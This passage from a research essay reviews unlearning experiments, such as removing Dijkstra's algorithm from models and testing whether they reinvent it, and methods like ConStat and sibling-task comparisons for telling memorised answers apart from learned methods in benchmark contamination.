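Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied a case where the closure has exact limits. They invented 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules for deducing one from another. For example, if Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, the rules imply that Wyatt is Camila's child. They call a fact deeply unlearned when it no longer follows from the remaining facts.

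Even here, there was usually no single correct removal set. For more than half the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 different sets that were each just large enough to block the deduction. The four unlearning methods they tested either left enough facts to deduce the target or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. Nobody has a complete list of facts and rules for real knowledge. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, consider it infeasible to find everything related to a fact, so they search only for chains up to a fixed length.

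These two studies also have a different goal from Yang's. They aim to make the target impossible to deduce, while a test of rediscovery requires that the model can still deduce it. An experimenter therefore has to decide how much of the derivation the model should redo, and remove only that part. This is much like deciding which documents to remove as a group, and the result applies only to that choice of what to remove.

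### Removing Dijkstra's algorithm

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version of the experiment in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They removed one well-known algorithm at a time from a model, rather than a full closure, and then gave the model a programming task that calls for that algorithm. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, covered 10 algorithms. The current version covers 20 and uses three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-4-12B).

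One of the 20 is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route from a starting point to every other point in a network. At each step, it picks the point nearest the start that it hasn't dealt with yet and checks whether going through that point shortens the route to its neighbours. In the task's example, the direct link from point 1 to point 2 has length 10. Point 3 is nearer, at distance 5, and a link of length 2 leads from there to point 2, so the best distance to point 2 falls to 7.

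In the first of two unlearning stages, the researchers replaced the algorithm's name with a random string in about 3,000 questions about it, so the original model answered that it had never heard of such a thing. They then put the real name back and fine-tuned the model on these answers.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on 40 to 60 questions, such as whether there is a greedy algorithm for shortest paths. The model answers each question 16 times, another language model gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Without the first stage, nearly every answer would get 0, and the model would have nothing to learn from. To keep the model from learning only to open with a refusal, the researchers made every answer begin with a phrase claiming to remember. They also trained on about 20,000 ordinary examples to preserve the model's other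 abilities.

An answer about Dijkstra's algorithm gets no reward if it mentions the name or says that a priority queue (a list that always gives the smallest item first) can solve shortest-path problems. It also gets no reward if it correctly describes the algorithm's central step, even as "a fresh derivation". The training therefore discourages the model from reinventing the algorithm, which the later test requires it to do.

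The researchers then used about 50 questions to check whether the model had forgotten the algorithm. In the paper's first version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking showed no knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm in 98.4% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the current instructions for judging answers count an answer as forgetting when there is too little information to tell. A model that declined to answer would therefore pass.

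### The programming task

The model must invent a method for finding shortest routes without adapting an existing one. For a network of N points and M links, the number of steps must not grow faster than N² + M. This rules out the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which may go through all the links N − 1 times. In a network of 1,000 points with links between nearly all of them, Bellman-Ford can take about a billion steps, while Dijkstra's algorithm takes a few million.

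The researchers enforced the limit by timing their own implementation on every test and allowing 0.1 seconds more than its longest average time. The model can run code and has up to 20 rounds. After each failed submission, the same unlearned model, acting as a checker, explains what went wrong without giving the solution.

In one successful run, Qwen3-4B-Thinking went through the older methods, wrote that it was giving up, and submitted a program that treated every link as having length 1. It then tried Bellman-Ford, which ran out of time. Its fourth-round program scanned all the remaining points for the nearest one and passed in 0.84 seconds. In a failed run, it was still submitting Bellman-Ford in round 20 and wrote that the stated time limit might be a mistake.

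Each task has eight versions and three levels of hint: none, a general hint and step-by-step instructions. The general hints differ in how much they reveal. The one for Dijkstra's algorithm is to select the nearest unvisited point and use it to update its neighbours, which is nearly the whole idea. The one for Strassen's algorithm, a fast way to multiply matrices, is to split each matrix into quarters and use fewer than eight multiplications, but the hard part is working out how.

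### How often the models recovered the algorithms

Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level. The recovery rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, and coverage is the share of algorithms recovered at least once.

Without hints, the unlearned models never recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms. Before unlearning, the average recovery rates on the same tasks were 80.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 38.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 80.3% for Gemma-4-12B. These original models had recovered 95%, 85% and 100% of the algorithms at least once, respectively, so Gemma had recovered all nine that the unlearned models never did.

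The table gives recovery rates for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on seven algorithms. The rates after unlearning are from the paper's first version, and those for the original model are from the current version. Some details changed between the two versions, including the hints for Strassen's algorithm, so small differences mean little.

| Algorithm | Original, no hint | Original, step-by-step | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step |
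|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (greatest common divisor) | 100% | 100% | 64.8% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 100% | 100% | 22.7% | 83.6% | 98.4% |
| Moore vote (majority item in a list) | 96.1% | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Prim (cheapest network linking all points) | 99.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Manacher (longest palindrome) | 94.5% | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| KMP (finding a word in a text) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
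| Strassen (fast matrix multiplication) | 0% | 38.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all ten algorithms in the first version, this model's average recovery rate after unlearning was 21.8% without hints, 48.5% with general hints and 80.9% with step-by-step instructions. Its coverage at those three hint levels was five, seven and nine algorithms.

For Dijkstra's algorithm without hints, the estimated removal effect is 77 points. For Strassen's it is zero, but only because the original model never succeeded without hints either. The rates at or near zero are also less certain than they look, because the researchers did only one unlearning run for each model and algorithm, and a second run might have removed more or less of the model's knowledge.

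### Is the recovery rate an upper bound?

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on how often a model that had never learned the algorithm would invent it. They argue that any knowledge left over from unlearning would make success more likely.

One check for leftover knowledge was to distill the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which means training a new model to reproduce its outputs. Knowledge that never appears in the outputs is less likely to pass to the new model. The distilled model could recover the same algorithms without hints, so hidden leftover knowledge is a less likely explanation for the successes.

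Damage to other abilities is a bigger problem for the upper bound because it lowers the recovery rate. A learned habit of avoiding the right idea would lower it too. General damage looks modest for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Its average score fell from 81.3% to 77.0% on AIME25 (competition mathematics problems) and from 55.2% to 50.3% on LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Avoidance is harder to measure because an aversion to one idea would hardly affect these scores.

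In one logged attempt, the Dijkstra-unlearned model seems to have avoided the algorithm. It wrote that it could use a priority queue "to select the next node with the smallest current distance", which is the algorithm's central idea. It then dropped the idea because it belonged to Prim's algorithm, which solves a different problem. During unlearning, the model had lost its reward if it mentioned that priority queues or Prim's algorithm could be used for shortest paths. One attempt can't show how common this was, but a model trained without Dijkstra's algorithm would not have been trained to avoid the idea.

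The rate also depends on how much help the model gets. In the first version of the experiment, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 11.7% of attempts without a checker, 22.7% when it checked its own work and 49.2% when a stronger model checked it. The stronger model had not unlearned the algorithm, so its feedback may have worked as a hint. But even the model's own feedback nearly doubled the rate, so the rate in one set-up doesn't set an upper bound on what the model could do in another.

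### What the step-by-step hints rule out

The results with step-by-step instructions partly address the concern that unlearning caused general damage. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking followed the instructions successfully in at least 98% of attempts for five of the seven algorithms in the table. It could still write the programs and did not refuse to work on the subject. General damage therefore can't explain why it never recovered Prim's or Manacher's algorithm without hints.

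With KMP, by contrast, the original model succeeded in every attempt when given step-by-step instructions, but the unlearned model succeeded in only 18.0%. The instructions contain the method, so lack of knowledge shouldn't matter much. Unlearning seems to have damaged the model's ability to carry out the method, and its 0% success rate without hints may partly reflect this damage.

Detailed hints can also make a task harder. The original Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 44.5% of attempts at the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, without hints but only 1.6% with step-by-step instructions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models given detailed hints try to implement the description instead of recalling the algorithm, and so make more mistakes. A low success rate with instructions is therefore evidence of damage from unlearning only when the original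 model does well with the same instructions, as it did for KMP.

The hints can't rule out avoidance, because they supply the idea that the model would otherwise have to propose. Unlearning could have trained the model never to suggest picking the nearest point, even if it would still pick that point when instructed.

A placebo would be a better control. Researchers could invent a programming puzzle whose solution no model has seen and measure how often a model solves it. They would then apply the same unlearning procedure to that solution and test the model again. Since the model had nothing to forget, any fall in its success rate would have to come from damage or avoidance. The size of that fall would show how much too low the recovery rates for real algorithms might be.

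### Blocking only the algorithm's name

Zhao and colleagues ran another control that shows how a model can fail without losing any knowledge. They left the original models unchanged but prevented them from writing the names of algorithms.

To find the tokens to block, the researchers collected the model's answers to the tasks and had another model pick out every algorithm name. They blocked the first token of each name, after a human review, and repeated the process for up to three rounds. They had to repeat it because a model that could no longer write "Dijkstra" wrote "Dijsktra" instead, and then "DJikstra". For Dijkstra's algorithm and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the final list had 42 tokens, including the beginnings of other algorithms' names, such as Prim and Bellman-Ford, and several single letters.

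The table gives average recovery rates without hints over the 20 algorithms, and scores on the AIME25 mathematics problems. The researchers added two larger models to this experiment.

| Model | Recovery, names allowed | Recovery, names blocked | AIME25, names allowed | AIME25, names blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 81.3% | 72.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 82.2% | 67.4% |
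| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 81.7% | 81.5% |

Recovery fell by 18 to 31 points even without any unlearning. In the two smaller models, general disruption may explain some of the fall, since the blocked tokens also occur in ordinary reasoning and the mathematics scores fell too. That explanation is much less convincing for the larger models. Their mathematics scores barely changed and their LiveCodeBench scores fell by only 3 to 5 points, but recovery still fell by about 20 points.

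Gemma-4-31B recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in only 28.1% of attempts with the names blocked. Its original average over 20 algorithms was 98.6%, so its rate on each must have been at least about 71%. Blocking the names therefore lowered its rate on Dijkstra's algorithm by more than 40 points.

This is probably because the name helps the model recall the method. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the name mattered a great deal for some algorithms and hardly at all for others. Its recovery rate fell from 94.5% to 18.0% for Manacher's algorithm and from 75.0% to zero for Pollard's rho algorithm, which finds factors of large numbers. But it still recovered KMP in 99.2% of attempts and Dijkstra's algorithm in 93.0%. In one of those attempts, it described picking the nearest point and updating its neighbours without naming the algorithm.

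Unlearning trains the model not to connect a problem with the algorithm's name. For Manacher's algorithm, breaking that connection could account for most of the fall in recovery after unlearning, even if the model still had the method. For KMP, losing the name made almost no difference, so the fall to zero must have another cause.

A model can also fail with its knowledge and vocabulary intact. The original Qwen3-4B-Instruct recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 2.3% of attempts without hints and in 89.8% with the general hint. It may have taken literally the instruction not to adapt existing methods. If researchers had tested this model only after unlearning and without hints, they could easily have blamed its failure on missing knowledge.

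### An equivalent test for a machine learning technique

A similar test for ML research could remove an agent's knowledge of pseudo-labelling, in which a model trains on its own predictions. Researchers would then give the agent a dataset with few labelled images and many unlabelled ones and see whether it came up with the technique.

The first difficulty is deciding what to unlearn. Pseudo-labelling is closely related to other methods, such as distillation, in which one model trains on another's predictions. An agent that still knows distillation needs only a small step to reinvent pseudo-labelling, just as a model that still knows Prim's algorithm needs only a small step to reinvent Dijkstra's.

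The technique may also be on the agent's computer. A single call to a standard Python library can apply pseudo-labelling, and the library's code and documentation explain how it works. Zhao and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem with Strassen's algorithm, and they blocked NumPy, a library that multiplies matrices. Liu, Ma and colleagues built *ARBench* to test whether models can write machine learning algorithms from scratch instead of calling libraries, and a test of reinvention would need similar restrictions. But an agent without its usual libraries might fail for reasons unrelated to the missing idea, so the original agent would have to work under the same restrictions.

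Grading is harder too. A sorting or path-finding program gives either the right output or the wrong one, and a time limit can exclude slower methods. Even so, automatic tests were not enough, so Zhao and colleagues read every accepted program. One program for finding the majority item in a list had passed by checking 64 randomly chosen items, although it could fail on some lists.

In ML, the outcome is usually a score, and there are many ways to raise it. The agent might reach the target with a better pretrained model or more varied training images, without using the unlabelled data. Evaluators could ban these alternatives, but each ban makes the intended answer more obvious. They could instead inspect the code for pseudo-labelling, but they would have to decide whether to count variants such as training on predicted probabilities instead of definite labels.

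The score also varies between training runs. Suppose pseudo-labelling raises accuracy by 1 percentage point on average, and repeated runs of the same program vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Even reducing the 95% margin of error on the difference to about 1 point would take eight runs with the technique and eight without it. These 16 runs could take days, whereas testing a path-finding program takes only a few seconds.

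*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test in ML, though it involves no unlearning. It is based on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In each of 19 tasks, an agent receives the training script that set one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. The agent may also get hints, which range from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. Training time is a clear measure of success, and the runs are short.

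The 2025 agents struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints. Unlearning would reveal little about such agents, because their success rate was already low. A newer agent would have to reproduce the improvements reliably before unlearning. If, after unlearning, it made 128 attempts at each of three hint levels, as in the experiment on algorithms, and each attempt took a day, testing a single technique would take 384 machine-days. Running the original agent for comparison would take another 384.

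## Recalling an answer or having learned a method: the cases compared

If leaving a document out of the training data makes an agent fail a task, the document may have contained the answer to that task, or it may have taught a method that the agent uses on many tasks. In a Kaggle contest, for example, removing a winner's notebook that the agent copies from memory could lower its score by 40 points, and so could removing a paper that taught it pseudo-labelling. If the agent needed those points to win a medal, the bare counterfactual definition counts the medal as contaminated in both cases. Most people would object only to the copied notebook, since human researchers also learn their methods from papers.

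### The case for counting both

A good reason to accept this result is that evaluators use ML research benchmarks partly to forecast whether AI systems could make discoveries, and no paper explains a discovery that nobody has made yet. An agent that needs the pseudo-labelling paper to win its medal has shown that it can apply a published method, but not that it would have thought of the method itself. Zhao and colleagues reason this way in their unlearning experiment. Although the algorithms they removed are textbook methods with many uses, they treat a model's failure to reinvent them as a sign that it has little ability to innovate.

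The bare definition also requires fewer decisions. Once an evaluator has chosen the removal set, they measure the removal effect by comparing two models on one task. A condition about generalisation brings in other tasks, and whoever chooses them can influence the result.

However, if "contamination" includes learning a method, a contaminated score may not be misleading. An agent that wins medals with methods it learned from papers will probably keep winning them in new contests, so a company that wants it for ordinary data science has no reason to discount its score. For the company's purpose, a success should count as contaminated only if the documents helped with the tested task but helped little with similar tasks.

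### Contamination as a gain that does not generalise

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define a model as contaminated if its benchmark score is artificially high and the advantage doesn't carry over to similar tasks, whatever the cause. They argue that finding test questions in the training data doesn't show whether the score still predicts real-world performance. Training data copied from the internet probably contain examples of almost any task, so it is also hard to decide how much overlap is too much.

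Their method compares the benchmark with a similar reference benchmark:

estimated inflation = actual score on the benchmark − score expected from the reference benchmark

The expected score comes from other models, because one benchmark may be harder than the other. Dekoninck and colleagues ran 20 models from well-known developers on both benchmarks. Suppose a new model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, beating 14 of the 20. Its expected score on the original benchmark is the score that would also beat 14 of them, with a smooth curve filling the gaps between models. In the paper's illustration, a model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark has an expected score of 37% on the original but actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

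The meaning of the result depends on the reference benchmark:

| Reference benchmark | What the model may have learned if its score is inflated |
|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | The exact wording |
| New questions of the same kind | The answers to particular questions |
| A different benchmark for the same ability | Something useful only on this benchmark |

To test ConStat, the researchers fine-tuned 70 models with various deliberate leaks and discarded nine whose training ended badly. ConStat detected 89% of the models that should have done worse on reworded questions and 98% of those that should have done worse on new ones. Its estimates of score inflation closely matched the difference in score between the leaked and unleaked halves of each benchmark (r² = 0.94).

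ConStat doesn't use a removal set, so its result can differ from the counterfactual one. A team might train a thousand versions of a model and publish the one with the best benchmark score. That score would probably be inflated, but there may be no document whose removal would lower it. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect something like this happened with the three top-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard in May 2024. They estimated that these models' scores were inflated by more than 10 points on several benchmarks.

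The opposite error is more likely on Kaggle. ConStat measures how much a model's score is inflated relative to other models, so it would detect no inflation if all the models had trained on the same winning notebooks and gained equally from them. Notebooks for the contests in MLE-bench have been public for years, so it is hard to find reference models that weren't trained on them.

### Comparing the loss on sibling tasks

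A retraining experiment can include the same condition without relying on other developers' models. The evaluator tests the models trained with and without the documents on both the target task and sibling tasks, as in the earlier pseudo-labelling example. Then

specific loss = fall in the success rate on the target − fall in the success rate on the siblings

Here are two invented examples:

| Removed from the training data (invented) | Medal rate in the target contest | Medal rate in sibling contests | Specific loss |
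|---|---|---|---|
| The winning notebooks | 60% → 20% | 50% → 45% | 40 − 5 = 35 points |
| A paper on a method | 60% → 20% | 50% → 15% | 40 − 35 = 5 points |

The removal effect is 40 points in both rows. Without the notebooks, the agent does nearly as well as before in the sibling contests, so most of what it learned from them was useful only in the target contest. Without the methods paper, it does much worse in all the contests. A specific loss of 5 points doesn't mean the paper was unimportant, so an evaluator should publish the removal effect too.

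The specific loss is imprecise because it combines four success rates. With 100 attempts for each rate, its 95% margin of error in these examples is between 17 and 19 points, even before allowing for differences between training runs. That many attempts is enough to distinguish a specific loss of 35 points from zero, but not one of 5 points.

The siblings should also be about as difficult as the target. Suppose they were much harder, and removing the methods paper lowered the medal rate in the sibling contests from 10% to 3%. The agent would have lost 70% of its medals in those contests, the same proportion as in the table, but the fall would be only 7 points. The specific loss would rise to 33 points, and the paper would look like a source of answers.

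Using old Kaggle contests as siblings creates another problem, because both models have trained on the siblings' winning notebooks. Suppose the agent learned pseudo-labelling from the target's notebooks, but the siblings' notebooks explain it too. Removing the target's notebooks would then barely affect scores on the siblings, and the specific loss would be large even though the agent had learned a general method. New contests without public solutions would avoid this, but someone would have to create them.

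### How the choice of siblings changes the verdict

The test is least reliable for a method that is useful on only one kind of task. Take a paper on recognising individual animals in photographs, and suppose that removing it lowers an agent's medal rate in a contest on identifying whales from 60% to 20%. The invented figures below show the specific loss for three choices of siblings:

| Sibling contests | Medal rate with the paper | Medal rate without it | Specific loss |
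|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying other individual animals | 50% | 15% | 5 points |
| Anything with photographs | 50% | 42% | 32 points |
| Any kind of machine learning | 50% | 49% | 39 points |

The paper and its effect on the whale contest are the same in every row. The agent seems to have learned a method when we compare the whale contest with other animal contests, but an answer when we compare it with machine learning in general.

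The results from Zhao and colleagues show how far this can go. In the current version of their paper, unlearning lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate on the algorithm tasks from 80.7% to 30.1%, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test, fell by only about 5 points. With LiveCodeBench as the sibling, the specific loss is about 46 points. Read naively, that would make Dijkstra's algorithm and the other textbook methods mere answers, because few programming problems need any one of them. (Some of the fall may also be a side effect of unlearning.)

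Siblings can also be too similar to the target. If Kaggle reran the whale contest with new photographs, last year's winning code might well win again. Removing the notebooks would then lower the medal rate by about as much in the new contest as in the old one, so the specific loss would be close to zero even if the agent was copying the code line by line.

The best choice of siblings depends on what people conclude from the score. If they take a medal as evidence that the agent is good at machine learning in general, the siblings should cover the whole field. A large specific loss would then mean that the medal is poor evidence of broad ability, though the agent may still have a real but narrow skill.

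### Two verdicts from one experiment

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, encountered this problem with real models. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. For MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, the related benchmark was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. For MBPP, a set of short Python problems, it was HumanEval.

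The training data contained exact copies of the test questions in some runs and "semantic duplicates" in others. Semantic duplicates are worded differently but have the same underlying problem, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The table gives changes in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points. The last two columns give the gain on the leaked half minus the gain on the siblings.

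| Fine-tuning data | Leaked half | Other half | Related benchmark | Specific gain, other half as siblings | Specific gain, related benchmark as siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 22.5 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 | 14.2 | 22.7 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 | 1.5 | −3.0 |

After training on half of the MuSR puzzles, the model improved just as much on the other half, so it can't have been recalling their answers. But it didn't improve on the detective puzzles in TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that a gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. The leak therefore counts as teaching a method if the siblings are the other half of MuSR, but nearly the whole gain counts as specific to MuSR if the sibling is TrueDetective.

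TrueDetective may be too hard to settle the question. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing would score about 24%, so the model may have been too weak to show any improvement. The researchers therefore call the control imperfect and recommend choosing a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

The MBPP rows are also uncertain. The gain on HumanEval has a margin of error of about 11 points. The search for semantic duplicates had also found at least one in Olmo 3's existing training data for every MBPP problem, so the "other half" was not new to the model. Still, exact copies seem to have helped mostly with the copied problems, while semantic duplicates seem to have helped about as much with the other problems as with the duplicated ones.

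These comparisons with the original model include any general effect of fine-tuning. The training examples also included worked explanations by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, which could have taught Olmo 3 how to reason through such stories. In another MuSR experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one model on 10,000 clean examples and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates. After ten passes, the contaminated Olmo model was 16.9 points ahead of the clean one on the leaked half of the benchmark and 11.4 points ahead on the other half. Most of the advantage again extended to the half that wasn't leaked, although part of the 11.4 points came from a late fall in the clean model's score.

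A reference benchmark can also differ from the target in something other than the skill it tests. Using the mathematics benchmark MathQA as the reference, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had a score inflated by 36 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. They found no significant inflation when they instead used reworded or newly written GSM8K questions as the reference. GSM8K lets the model write out its working, while their version of MathQA required it to choose an option immediately. They suspect that this difference explains the 36-point estimate, because Phi-2's training had focused on reasoning.

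### Leaked and clean tests of the same ability

Kocyigit and Yildirim used a version of the sibling test to check whether later training turns leaked answers into skill. Their experiment with leaked copies of GSM8K and MBPP, described earlier, used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion. It compared contaminated and clean versions of each model after the same clean post-training.

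Their siblings were GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval for Python. For mathematics, they calculated

gap difference = (contaminated − clean score on GSM8K) − (contaminated − clean score on GSMPlus)

This is the specific loss from removing the leaked test sets. It is positive when the leak helped more on GSM8K than on GSMPlus.

Post-training gave the contaminated models a lead of up to about 4 points on the leaked benchmarks. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, this advantage was almost entirely limited to those benchmarks, but after reinforcement learning, the models also had a smaller advantage on two clean benchmarks, GSMPlus and HumanEval. With fine-tuning, the amount by which the advantage on leaked benchmarks exceeded the advantage on clean ones grew with model size, while with reinforcement learning it shrank and even became negative.

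Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning can turn a leak into something more general. If so, one model could recall answers from the leaked documents while another learns a method from the same documents, depending on how their developers trained them afterwards. This would matter for ML research agents, many of which go through a lot of reinforcement learning.

The effects are too small to establish this firmly. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so when accuracy is near 50%, the difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of almost 4 points, if we treat the scores as independent, as the study does. For HumanEval, with 164 problems, the margin is about 11 points. The evidence is a pattern across several models that all took the same tests. The code results cover only the larger models, because the smaller ones' scores were too noisy.

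GSMPlus isn't independent of GSM8K either, because its creators made it by editing GSM8K problems. A model that had memorized the steps of a GSM8K solution might be able to reuse them on an edited version. HumanEval doesn't have this problem, but it is less similar to MBPP in difficulty.

The contaminated models may also have learned the format of the test. The researchers added the leaked questions in the same format they later used for testing, and they suspect that the matching format and the higher quality of the leaked text contributed to the general gains. A model that has learned how to lay out its answer can score higher on a clean benchmark without being better at mathematics. Training the clean models on an equal number of other problems in the same format would control for this.

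### Why surviving a rewording does not prove skill

Rewording a benchmark is much easier than finding good siblings, but it may not reliably test whether a model has learned a method. The gains from leaked MATH problems did disappear when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, which seems to support using rewording as such a test.

LeakScale showed that gains can survive paraphrasing even when a model hasn't learned a method. The models that Singh fine-tuned had learned only arbitrary facts, yet their gains survived because the key stayed the same.

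Testing on sibling tasks leads to the right conclusion here. Each adapter was trained on half of the task families and did no better than guessing on the other half, which can serve as siblings. The whole gain was therefore specific to the facts in the training data.

Dekoninck and colleagues found a milder version of this in models they had deliberately contaminated with GSM8K. Among the models that failed the rewording test, the estimated inflation averaged 2.28 times as large when measured against new questions as when measured against reworded ones, so rewording revealed less than half of it. The rewording test did not detect the models trained on reworded questions or those trained for only one pass.

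The table compares the main cases by what the researchers changed, what they used as a reference, and how far the effect extended beyond the target.

| Study | What changed | Reference | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Copies of the MATH test added to pretraining | Clean models of the same size | Nothing, even to reworded problems |
| Singh | Arbitrary facts added in fine-tuning | The same model fine-tuned on other facts | The gain extended to reworded tasks with the same key, but not to other families |
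| Spiesberger and colleagues | Half of MuSR added in fine-tuning | The original model | The full gain extended to the other half, but not to TrueDetective |
| Kocyigit and Yildirim | GSM8K and MBPP added to pretraining | Clean models with the same post-training | Almost nothing after fine-tuning, a small gain after reinforcement learning |
| Ruis and colleagues | Nothing: they estimated documents' influence | Other questions of the same type | Documents that influenced one reasoning question tended to influence similar ones |
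| Zhao and colleagues | One algorithm unlearned at a time | The original model | General programming scores fell slightly |

The kind of document alone does not determine whether a model memorizes an answer or learns a method. The leaked MATH problems came with full worked solutions, which explain methods, but models with at most 344 million parameters learned only the text. Olmo 3, which is about 20 times larger and could already solve two-thirds of the MuSR puzzles, learned something from the leaked half that also worked on the other half. A capable agent may likewise learn a general technique from a notebook that a weaker one could only memorize. An evaluator who measures the specific loss on a small model therefore can't assume that a frontier model would have the same loss, even with identical removal sets and sibling contests.
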